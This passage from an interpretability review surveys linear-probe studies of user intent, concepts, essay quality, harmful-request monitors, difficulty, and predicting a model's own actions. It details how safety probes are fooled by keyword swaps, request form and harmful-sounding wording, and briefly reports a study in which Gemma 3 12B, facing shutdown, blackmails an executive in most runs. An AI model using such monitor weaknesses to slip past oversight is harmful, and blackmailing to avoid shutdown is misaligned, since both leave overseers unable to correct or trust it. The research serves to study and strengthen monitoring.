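Kwon's study of intent, which includes the two messages about a birdhouse, follows most of this procedure. It uses 120 messages, two for each of 60 objects. In one, the sender wants recognition for making the object, and in the other, the sender wants it evaluated. The probe used the activation at the last position before the model's reply. Both messages about an object end identically, so any difference between their activations at that position must have come from the opening, through attention.

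The model could still have carried over particular words, such as "proud" or "flaws". To guard against this, Kwon tested the probe on held-out phrasings, where the bag-of-words baseline scored 0.48. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the probe scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. The best of ten probes with shuffled labels scored 0.56 to 0.61 at these layers. When Kwon allowed the wording to reveal the label, the probe was already perfect at layer 6. The gradual rise in the main experiment therefore suggests that the model computes the distinction over many layers.

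The probe also scored 1.00 in five other models, from the Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Llama families, and 0.99 in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It scored 0.99 in the base checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, so these models learned the distinction from predicting text, without training as assistants.

The probe might have scored high just by detecting instructions, since the senders who wanted evaluation gave one ("be blunt") and the others gave none. Kwon therefore wrote a version in which both kinds of sender make a request, and those who don't want evaluation ask the reader just to celebrate. The probe still did far better than predictions based on the words alone.

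A harder test uses messages that only hint at the sender's wish, whereas the earlier messages stated it. The sender might mention that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests that they want appreciation, or that it is going into their portfolio, which suggests that they want scrutiny. Probes identified the intended wish with 87 to 95 percent accuracy across the six models. The bag-of-words baseline rose to 65 percent, so the wish was partly predictable from individual words.

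A birthday present also sounds warmer than a portfolio. To separate warmth from intent, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for both intents, trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. The probe scored 0.83 in Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. The directions for intent and warmth were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity between 0.08 and 0.16. Kwon concludes that the probe detects intent rather than warmth. The Qwen result is convincing, but 0.63 is not far above chance, and much of what the Llama probe learned from warm messages evidently didn't carry over to neutral ones.

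Kwon ran similar tests on messages from people who describe a difficulty and want either to be heard or to have it solved. The table gives the range of results across the models tested. For the messages in which both senders make a request, it uses the result from the best of three layers.

| Contrast | Probe accuracy | Bag-of-words accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition or evaluation, stated | 1.00 | 0.46–0.48 |
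| Recognition or evaluation, both senders make a request | 0.96–1.00 | 0.69 |
| Recognition or evaluation, unstated | 0.87–0.95 | 0.65 |
| To be heard or helped, stated | 0.97–1.00 | 0.79 |
| To be heard or helped, unstated | 0.71–0.86 | 0.57 |

The baseline is high for people who say they want to be heard, because it is hard to ask for that without using words that give it away. Some intents may not allow the clean design that worked for recognition and evaluation. For example, the customer could hardly ask for a replacement in her letter without mentioning one.

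A perfect score on 120 messages is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the messages share eight pairs of openings, so the test of new wording amounts to about eight trials. The probe might also beat the bag-of-words baseline by responding to related vocabulary. A language model starts with similar vectors for words with similar meanings, such as "flaws" and "mistakes", whereas a bag-of-words classifier treats them as unrelated. The rise from 0.74 to 1.00 suggests that the probe detects more than related vocabulary, but averaging the vectors of the input words would have made a stricter baseline.

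The templates are another limitation. The trained probe correctly classified all 23 freely written messages that Kwon tried, such as one from a person who had just finished a first 5k run, but Kwon wrote those messages too and calls the result a smoke test. Kwon did the study alone, as an independent researcher, and tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters. The study is still the most direct evidence here that models track what a sender wants, at least when the sender is a character in a short invented message.

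### Using the direction to change replies

Kwon tried two ways of steering Qwen2.5-3B away from giving unrequested feedback to people who wanted recognition. The first, which used the difference of means at layer 24, failed a basic check because pushing toward evaluation did not produce more feedback than pushing toward recognition. It often made the unwanted feedback more common. Kwon's explanation is that the average activation for people who want recognition also reflects the model's tendency to offer them feedback, so pushing toward that average strengthens the tendency.

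The second attempt steered the model with the weights of a logistic probe at layer 30, a layer Kwon chose after trying many. At half strength, this raised the share of replies without an offer of feedback from 65 to 82 percent, and at full strength to 98 percent. Stronger steering made the replies incoherent. Three people, including Kwon, also judged a sample of replies without knowing which came from the steered model. By their majority vote, steering raised the share without unrequested feedback from 71 to 100 percent.

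Kwon changed the method and the layer together, and cautions that the experiment cannot show which change made the difference. A separate sweep suggests that the layer mattered. Steering at layer 24 gave 67 percent, hardly better than no steering, while steering at layer 28 gave 100 percent. Searching for the best layer could have exaggerated the effect, so Kwon also used half of the objects to fit the direction and choose the layer, and the other half to test the steering. The share still rose from 70 to 100 percent in Qwen2.5-3B, and from 53 to 87 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

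The comparison with random directions is less reassuring, because the largest random effect was almost as large as that of the chosen direction. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering toward evaluation produced feedback in 17 of 24 replies, and steering toward recognition produced it in 3, a difference of 14. The largest difference among 48 random directions of the same length was 13. In Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen direction produced a difference of 16, and the largest from a random direction was 15.

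Steering toward recognition also reduced feedback to people who wanted criticism. The share of them who received feedback fell from around 80 percent to around 10 percent in these two Qwen models, and from 68 to 42 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Kwon argues that the direction does not simply control whether the model gives feedback, because it is nearly at right angles to the direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. But if steering had made the models respond better to what each sender wanted, people who asked for blunt criticism should still have received it. In the Qwen models, the intervention looks more like overriding the sender's wish than helping the model act on it.

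Three of the six models needed little intervention, since they already left out unrequested feedback in 82 to 93 percent of their replies. In Qwen2.5-3B, an explicit instruction about what the sender wanted raised the share to 93 percent, which was within the margin of error of the result from steering. A vague hint to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45 percent. The probe had some success detecting an unstated wish to be heard or helped, but steering with its direction was not reliable, because random directions changed the replies about as much.

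### Ambition, investigation, democracy and envy

Abdelwahab and colleagues wanted probes that use little compute and could monitor a model for many concepts while it runs. They drew 30,000 templates from sentences in old books on Project Gutenberg. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one passage that implied the concept and another that didn't, both copying the structure of the original. One template describes a woman who spends a day and a night baking bread. In the version that implies ambition, a woman works day and night for weeks on innovative apps, and in the other, a woman spends an evening and a morning sorting family albums. The researchers kept only pairs to which a separate GPT-4o classifier gave opposite labels and dropped any that named the concept outright, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept.

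The probes were trained on seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of probes on the last token's activation in Llama-3-8B.

| Concept | Layer 15, all 4,096 weights | Layer 32, all 4,096 weights | Layer 32, 80 weights | Layer 32, 40 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 91 | 92 | 88 | 84 |
| Investigation | 90 | 92 | 87 | 83 |
| Democracy | 96 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
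| Envy | 95 | 94 | 87 | 81 |

To make the smaller probes, Abdelwahab and colleagues first compressed the activations with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which data vary most. They found those directions from the original templates, without using concept labels. A probe with 80 weights has little room to learn a complicated rule, so its accuracy suggests that the activations already separate the two classes in a fairly simple way. Even in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, full probes on the last layer scored between 87 and 95 percent.

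The researchers also trained probes on randomized labels and on activations from random input tokens, and accuracy fell to around 50 percent in both cases. This makes it unlikely that the original probes were only fitting noise, but the accuracy of a probe that relied entirely on vocabulary would also fall to around 50 percent in these tests.

Vocabulary explains much of the result. Before the first layer, each token has a fixed vector that does not depend on its neighbours. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged these vectors over each passage and trained a probe on the averages, which detected ambition with 87 percent accuracy. Averaging discards word order, much as a bag-of-words classifier does, but the probe could still succeed because phrases such as "innovative apps" and "family albums" come from different areas of life. A full probe at the last layer reached 92 percent, gaining 5 of the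 13 percentage points between 87 percent and perfect accuracy.

Abdelwahab and colleagues also tested the probes on longer texts. For each concept, they generated 50 stories of 32 sentences, in which the concept appeared only in the two sentences that linked the paragraphs. They ran the probe after every word and averaged its output over the stories. The average rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it elsewhere. When they instead used a running average of all the activations up to each word, the pattern disappeared because the earlier sentences diluted the effect of the linking ones.

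Abdelwahab and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do more than count words. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a word counter that looked only at the current sentence would not have its counts diluted by earlier sentences and might have followed the stories just as well. They also chose the layer for each concept by how well it followed the same stories. In Llama-3-8B, the best layer was 7 for democracy and 31 for investigation. The experiment does show that the last token's activation changes quickly when the subject changes, which a monitor would need.

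The ambition and envy belong to invented characters, so the probes give no evidence about the writer's aims. The researchers add that their training and test passages came from the same generator and prompts, and that accuracy might be lower on text from other sources.

### How well an essay is written

*Activations as Features* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a public collection of school essays on eight assigned topics, scored by human raters. Some scores covered the whole essay, and others a single trait, such as organization, word choice or conventions (roughly, grammar, spelling and punctuation).

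The researchers gave each model the assignment, the essay and an instruction to evaluate a particular aspect of the essay. They then trained linear probes to predict the raters' score from the outputs of individual attention heads at the last token, rather than from the residual stream. Attention heads are the units that carry out a layer's attention. Llama-2-7b has 1,024 of them, and the researchers trained a separate probe for each. To test whether the probes transferred to a new topic, they trained them on seven topics and tested them on the eighth.

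They measured agreement with the raters using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The best model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 0.654, ranging from 0.521 on topic 7 to 0.718 on topic 4. A 2025 system designed for scoring essays on new topics averaged 0.597. But Chi and colleagues picked the best head by its results on the test essays, and they point out that this rules out a fair comparison. Out of a thousand probes, some will do well on a topic partly by luck.

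Transfer also depended on the trait. With Qwen3-8B, agreement averaged 0.709 for overall quality and 0.542 for conventions, the lowest of the nine scores. Conventions is probably the trait closest to care, since checking a text mostly removes small mistakes. In Llama-2-7b, leaving out the topic 7 essays during training raised agreement on conventions in topic 8 by 23 percent, so training the probe on one topic could make it worse at scoring conventions in another.

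A probe can do poorly on a new topic even if the model represents quality well there. In a controlled task where he could calculate the floor and ceiling for a probe's score exactly, Garg found that the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's score was about four-fifths of the way from floor to ceiling both times. The essay grades for topic 7 might similarly be harder for any method to predict from the text. We can't tell from the essay results without a floor and a ceiling for each topic.

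Chi and colleagues also compared the directions for different traits. Because essays have several possible scores, they could not simply subtract one group from another. They took the difference between the average activations for every pair of scores, always subtracting the lower from the higher, and added up the results. With scores from 1 to 4, that gives

d = 3μ₄ + μ₃ − μ₂ − 3μ₁

before scaling to length 1, where μ₄ is the average activation for essays with a score of 4. On five of the eight topics, the directions for different traits had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in all three models they compared. A direction labelled "organization" may therefore mostly express how good the essay is overall. Chi and colleagues suggest that the raters' judgements of the traits were not independent either.

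The result depended heavily on telling the model to evaluate the essay. When Llama-2-7b received the essay alone, average agreement fell from 0.652 to 0.527, even though the researchers still picked the best heads on the test essays. A 2020 scoring system that relied partly on hand-designed features did slightly better, at 0.543. The 0.652 therefore largely reflects what a model computes when told to judge an essay. A model that is only predicting the next word of the customer's letter may compute much less about the letter's quality.

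Even a perfect probe for these scores would not measure effort, because the raters judged only the finished essays, and a skilled student can earn a high score quickly. To train a probe for effort, a researcher would need essays with recorded writing times and would have to compare essays of similar quality by writers of similar skill.

### Age, nationality and other traits of the author

Models can also infer lasting facts about an author, an ability the essayist Gwern calls "truesight" in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*. Gwern claims that models can work out an author's age, sex and nationality, and can often identify a well-known writer from a single paragraph. Gwern also argues that asking a model gives only a lower bound on what it has inferred, because the model may be unable to put the information into words, or nobody may ask the right question.

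The essay proposes an experiment in which a model predicts one author's text while its activations are set to represent another author. The loss in accuracy would show how much the model gains from inferring who is writing. This would quantify the small advantage that an estimate of the customer's care might give, but the essay reports no results.

Laubrock's pilot work fits the argument about lower bounds. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged short German chat messages, many of which those two had written. None identified more than 16 percent of the AI messages as AI, whichever version of the question they received.

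Questioning models can still reveal a good deal about which personal traits they can infer from text. *SPARC* (2026) describes earlier work by Staab and colleagues, who tested models on 520 real Reddit profiles labelled with eight personal attributes. The models could infer these attributes without having memorised the posts. But a correct guess may rest on a stereotype. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) notes that in ordinary text, formal writing and older authors often go together. A model that guesses age from formality will therefore be right about many writers but wrong about a teenager who writes formally. The paper tests six leading models on writing that breaks this pattern, by authors whose ages are on record, and finds that the models misjudge who wrote it.

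## When a probe reads the words or the situation instead of the intention

Companies that offer language models want to catch requests for help with violence or crime before the model answers them. A probe can do this with little extra computation, since it uses activations the model already computes. Many such probes have scored close to 100 percent, and some researchers have taken this as evidence that models represent a user's harmful intent. Like the wish for praise in Kwon's messages, that intent belongs to the person the request portrays. Kwon matched the messages so that only their openings differed, but the data for harmful-intent probes usually combine harmful requests from one collection with ordinary instructions from another, and the two collections can differ in many ways besides harm.

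### Harmless requests in a harmful form

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes of this kind on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using the last token's activation in the last layer. Accuracy was above 98 percent on held-out prompts from the training collections but fell sharply on other collections. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B was trained to separate the harmful requests in the ForbiddenQuestions collection from the ordinary instructions in the Alpaca collection. It scored 99.4 percent on held-out prompts from these two, but identified only 0.4 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, which was not in its training data.

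AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a probe that labelled every prompt harmless would score zero on it. The probe tested here correctly labelled 94.6 percent of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another collection new to it, so it evidently labelled almost all unfamiliar prompts harmless. It may still have given harmful prompts higher harmfulness scores than harmless ones, but accuracy at a fixed boundary cannot show this.

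Wang and colleagues ran three studies to find out what the probes had learned. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words or short runs of words, on the same collections. These scored between 84 and 100 percent on held-out prompts, mostly above 95 percent. A detector can therefore do well on this data without access to a language model.

In the next study, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes should have labeled all the cleaned requests "harmless", but they did so for only 8 to 37 percent, depending on the model and the collections.

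To find what had misled the probes, the researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned requests so that they no longer had the typical form of the harmful ones. Accuracy largely recovered. The table gives accuracy in percent for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection.

| Model | Harmful collection | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
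| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The probes also responded to single words. They wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". Probes on the first layer, where a model has hardly begun to combine words, already scored between 94 and 98 percent on the training collections.

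For the cleaned prompts, GPT-4o was told to substitute harmless words that sound or look like the originals, with "lauder clothes" given as a replacement for "launder money". A model could easily process "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder", which would make calling the prompt harmful a more reasonable mistake. Paraphrasing may have removed many of these similar words along with the form, so the recovery in the last column doesn't prove that form alone caused the errors.

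The experiments are also better evidence about the probes than about the models. During training, the form of a request separated the two collections as well as its harmfulness did, so nothing in the training favored a probe that detects harmfulness. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly for 96.5 to 100 percent of them. They conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. That is plausible, and the reverse of Laubrock's result, where probes did better than the models' own answers. But the direct questions covered the original collections, on which counting words also works well, so the cleaned prompts would have made a better test.

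If a model judges harm well when asked, adding the question to the prompt might also make harm easier to detect with a probe, much as an instruction to evaluate improved Chi and colleagues' essay probes. But any added text could change the activations, so *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) pairs a closing reminder about intent with a reminder of the same length that doesn't mention intent.

### Control tasks and what they miss

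Worries about what probes learn are older than current language models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of revealing what the activations already encode. Their control task gives every word a random label, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. If "seal" gets label 7, it has label 7 in "the door seal leaks" and in "seal the envelope". A probe can succeed only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang then calculate

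selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, so a probe that scores 97 percent on the real task and 70 percent on the control has a selectivity of 27 points. "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" found that, for labelling parts of speech, simple linear probes had higher selectivity than larger networks of similar accuracy.

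*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected to the design of the control task. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so a probe does best by memorising the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who has the activations. An elaborate probe makes the message longer, which counts against the result.

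Neither proposal addresses the problem that Wang and colleagues found. Random labels, like shuffled ones, cannot reveal that a probe relies on vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that activations encode the target property. A control that tests whether a probe relies on a particular surface cue must preserve the link between that cue and the label.

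*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for one cue. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting how early a state occurs. The control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Researchers could use the same method for complaint letters by shuffling the labels "careful" and "hasty" only among letters of similar length and measuring how much of the probe's accuracy remains.

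### Removing the telling words

Lexical ablation tests more directly whether a probe relies on keywords. The researcher deletes the words that best predict the label and runs the probe again. *The Illusion of Intent*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that such deletions lowered the AUROC of malicious-intent probes from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models. The paper describes the probes as sophisticated keyword counters.

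The drop shows that the probes depended on those words. But an uninformative score would get an AUROC of 0.5, because a random harmful prompt would outscore a random harmless one half the time. At 0.10, the harmful prompt scores higher only one time in ten. Reversing the sign of the score would give an AUROC of 0.90, so something in the shortened prompts still separated the two classes well, but the probe ranked them the wrong way round.

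An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a probe's score is

5 × (number of alarming words) + 0.1 × (length in words)

Suppose a probe gives a score of 6 to harmful prompts, which have ten words including one alarming word, and a score of 2 to harmless prompts, which have twenty words and no alarming ones. It ranks the prompts perfectly. Deleting the alarming word lowers the harmful prompts' score to 0.9 and leaves the harmless prompts at 2. Every harmless prompt now ranks above every harmful one, so the AUROC is 0. Reversing the probe's sign would make the ranking perfect again, but the probe would be detecting length.

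A reversed ranking is therefore poor evidence that the activations lack information about intent. It is also poor evidence that they contain it, because the remaining difference could come from length, broken grammar or some other effect of the deletions. One check is to delete the same number of words from the harmless prompts too. Another is to show the shortened prompts to human readers. A probe shouldn't be penalized for missing a harmful purpose that no reader could find, as in "How do I make a", and the ceiling in Garg's method is meant to prevent this.

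Pairs of prompts with shared vocabulary require no deletion. *The Illusion of Intent* tests probes on benign and malicious prompts that use the same words for different purposes, and finds further weaknesses in the probes. It also proposes training probes on such pairs, a method called Contrastive Intent Probing, which made them considerably more robust in a preliminary pilot.

Balancing the words across the two classes should help because anything a word contributes equally to both averages cancels out in a difference-of-means direction, μ₁ − μ₀. In a trained probe, a weight on a word that is equally common in both classes does little to reduce the training error. The probe then has to use how the words combine, but it could still pick up on a habit of whoever wrote the pairs, such as putting the harmless purpose at the end.

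### Better than keywords on one set of prompts

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared probes with text-only classifiers on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" (safe) and "How can I kill a person?" (unsafe). He kept each type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart and tested each probe only on types that were not in its training data. The models were base models, so whatever the probes found had come from pretraining.

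Probes for harmful requests reached an AUROC between 0.878 and 0.931 on four models. The best text-only classifier, which used runs of three to five characters, reached 0.728, and prompt length scored 0.508, close to chance. The probes scored highest in all eight test groups on all four models. This is the best evidence here that such a probe can detect more than keywords.

Tsatsos then applied the same probes to prompts from OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound harmful. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's lead over that classifier was only 0.03. The following results use the probe's default threshold, an estimated 50 percent chance that a prompt is unsafe.

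| Prompts | Share flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| OR-Bench, toxic | 59–81% |
| OR-Bench, harmless but harmful-sounding | 29–42% |
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 0–3% |

The probes thus partly detect how harmful a request sounds. When Tsatsos set their boundary to catch 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. He worked alone and trained the probes on only 450 prompts. OR-Bench's labels come from a moderation process, so some of the apparent false alarms may be disputable. The most cautious interpretation is that these base models encode something about harm beyond the vocabulary, but that a probe trained on prompts constructed in one way also picks up much that is unrelated to harm.

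Tsatsos's text-only classifier, like Kwon's bag-of-words baseline, treated words with similar meanings, such as "kill" and "murder", as unrelated. *Structured but Silent* (2026) included a stricter baseline, a classifier on sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The paper addressed a related problem, predicting which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three parts of the label right 60.45 percent of the time, compared with 35.91 to 38.64 percent for the baselines. Similar vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though the result concerns the capabilities a query needs, not its sender's intent.

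Changing how a probe combines evidence can also help. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that monitor long conversations token by token. A few high-scoring tokens often decided the outcome, so harmless discussions among specialists set off alarms. In earlier work, adding harmless specialist text to the training data had not solved this. The paper instead averaged the scores of the eight most suspicious 16-token stretches of text and penalised uneven scores in harmless conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the new probes caught 35.55 percent more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong earlier ones. This protects against false alarms from one isolated term, but a biology lecture with alarming terms throughout might still set one off.

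Some probes do work well on new data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie et al. trained probes on synthetic conversations and report robust results on varied real ones. But their target was whether the stakes of a conversation are high, which is a fact about the situation, so the probes should respond to the situation.

### What a model is about to do

Besides users' intentions, researchers also probe for what a model itself is about to do, and sometimes call this its intention. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) defines the "intention state" as the hidden states just before the first output token, whatever they contain, and does not claim that models have conscious intentions. By this definition, a model has an intention state before every reply, even if it is only going to repeat a word. Vera's probes on these states predict whether the answer will be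 correct, not what the model is aiming to do.

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether readouts of a model's internal state can warn of a harmful action before it happens. In one test, they started Llama-3.1-8B's reply with the beginning of an unsafe answer and probed the activation at the last token of that text. Probes identified the prompt's domain with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the most common outcome.

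A score can reach an AUROC of 0.8 by tracking only the domain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dataset has equal numbers of medical and financial cases, and that a model goes on to behave unsafely in 80 percent of the medical cases and 20 percent of the financial ones. Every medical case gets the same high score, and every financial case gets the same low score. If we draw one unsafe and one safe case at random, the probability that the unsafe case is medical and the safe one is financial is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the score ranks these pairs correctly. With probability 0.32, both cases come from the same domain, and these ties count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, although the score cannot distinguish unsafe from safe cases within either domain.

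When Fomin and colleagues trained a probe on one domain and tested it on another, this advantage disappeared for five of the six ordered pairs of domains. In a separate test, a direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from the original, but its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe reply.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. In the study, two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, could call a software tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Probes on the activations just before the model began its visible reasoning predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. The prediction became less reliable early in the reasoning and recovered by the end.

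Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models with the difference between the average activations for the two choices. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, this reversed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction of steering. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it set the volume to 100.

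The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Before the first output token, activations depend only on the prompt, so every probe at that point detects some property of the situation. For tool calls, the situation nearly determines the action, because the benchmarks consist largely of requests that an available tool either fits or doesn't. Even if the activations encoded only that a suitable tool was available, a probe could predict the model's choice very well. Fomin and colleagues studied behaviour that the prompt's domain doesn't determine, and they tested whether probes transferred between domains. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained and tested their probes within each benchmark.

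Steering doesn't show which of the two readings is right either. Pushing the activations toward "a suitable tool is available" could make a model call a tool, just as pushing them toward "call a tool" could. Treating a volume control as a music player fits the first explanation at least as well as the second. Cases where the model makes the wrong choice are informative, because a probe that still predicts the model's choice there must be detecting more than which action is correct.

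A stricter test keeps the prompt fixed. In *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, Gemma 3 12B faces shutdown and can blackmail an executive, which it does in about two-thirds of runs on the same prompt. The activations before the first output token are the same in every run, so a probe at that point could at best estimate how often the model blackmails, not which runs will end in blackmail. Fomin and colleagues make a similar point with emotion directions, which could not distinguish two scenarios before their wording diverged.

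Once the runs diverge, a probe can use the differences between them. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* applies a probe at every generated token and finds that the way its output changes over the whole course of the reasoning distinguishes future behaviour better than a single reading does. But by then the model has written different text in each run, so a probe must outperform a classifier that sees only that text to show that it detects more than the words.

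The table matches each rival explanation for a probe's success with a control and the result that would favour the rival.

| What the probe may be detecting | Control | Result that favours the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it has enough weights to fit noise | Shuffled labels or a control task | It does as well on random labels |
| Telling words | Text-only classifier; pairs with shared vocabulary | Words alone do as well, or the probe fails on the pairs |
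| Words with related meanings | Classifier on sentence embeddings | Embeddings do as well |
| The form of one collection | Harmless content in the same form, then paraphrased | The label follows the form |
| Length or position | Labels shuffled only within one length or position | The shuffled version does as well |
| How harmful a request sounds | Harmless prompts that sound harmful | Many false alarms |
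| Topic or domain | Training on one domain and testing on another | No gain over the most common answer |
| The correct action instead of the model's choice | Cases in which the model chooses wrongly | The probe predicts the correct action |
| The prompt instead of the course of a particular run | Repeated runs from one prompt | Every run gets the same forecast |
| The text that the model has already written | Classifier on the output so far | The output alone does as well |

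## Signals of difficulty and effort while a model works

A model's effort seems easier to measure than a writer's because anyone can count the tokens it writes, though it is less obvious how that count relates to effort. At a given context length, a transformer does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, whether the problem is a hard proof or 2 + 2. It can do more computation on a problem only by writing more tokens before it answers. In research on reasoning models, "effort" therefore usually means the number of tokens written. Some developers also offer an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, which changes how much a model tends to write. The setting can work whether or not the model has any concept of effort.

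A model can give better or worse answers with the same amount of computation. *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* (Hu and Franke, 2024) tested models on cognitive reflection tasks, which have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning. Prompts about personality or metabolic, physical and social circumstances shifted their preferences between the intuitive answer and the correct one. Hu and Franke also converted the activations of intermediate layers into next-token predictions, and found that early layers favoured the intuitive answer even when the model ended up preferring the correct one.

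They call this evidence suggestive. A model that does worse after a prompt about someone unable to think clearly has still done as much computation. It may be predicting what such a person would say, as the model in Andreas's example did for Professor Smith. That would suggest it has learned how people's states affect their answers, not that it tried less hard itself.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes a measure of effort based on how predictions change between layers. It counts the tokens whose predictions settle only in deep layers and calls their share of the output the deep-thinking ratio. This ratio correlated strongly with accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks. However, it measures only how late predictions settle, and a token that settles late passes through the same number of layers as any other.

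### Difficulty for people and for models

If a model writes more for harder problems, it may be estimating their difficulty before it starts. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, looked for such an estimate in 60 models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They trained linear probes on activations at the end of the prompt to predict difficulty scores for school competition mathematics (AMC), programming contests (Codeforces) and simpler mathematical word problems (GSM8K). The AMC and Codeforces scores came from people's results, and the GSM8K scores came from language models' results.

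The table gives the best Spearman correlation for each collection. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Problems | Source of the difficulty scores | Best model and layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | People | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, layer 38 | 0.88 |
| Codeforces | People | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, layer 42 | 0.81 |
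| GSM8K | Language models | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, layer 35 | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode what people find difficult better than what language models find difficult. But the human scores were for competition problems, while the model scores were for GSM8K problems. GSM8K problems probably vary less in difficulty, which would make them harder to rank regardless of who supplied the scores. The study also had no text-only baseline. Even models with half a billion parameters reached at least 0.82 on AMC, so much of a problem's difficulty may be predictable from its wording.

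A follow-up from the same group, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), fixed both weaknesses. The group had models repeatedly attempt AMC problems that had human difficulty scores. One set of probes predicted the human scores, and another predicted the share of attempts the model would get right. For comparison, the group fitted a regression to the problems' words, giving rarer words more weight.

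| Model and setting | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: words | Own success: probe | Own success: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

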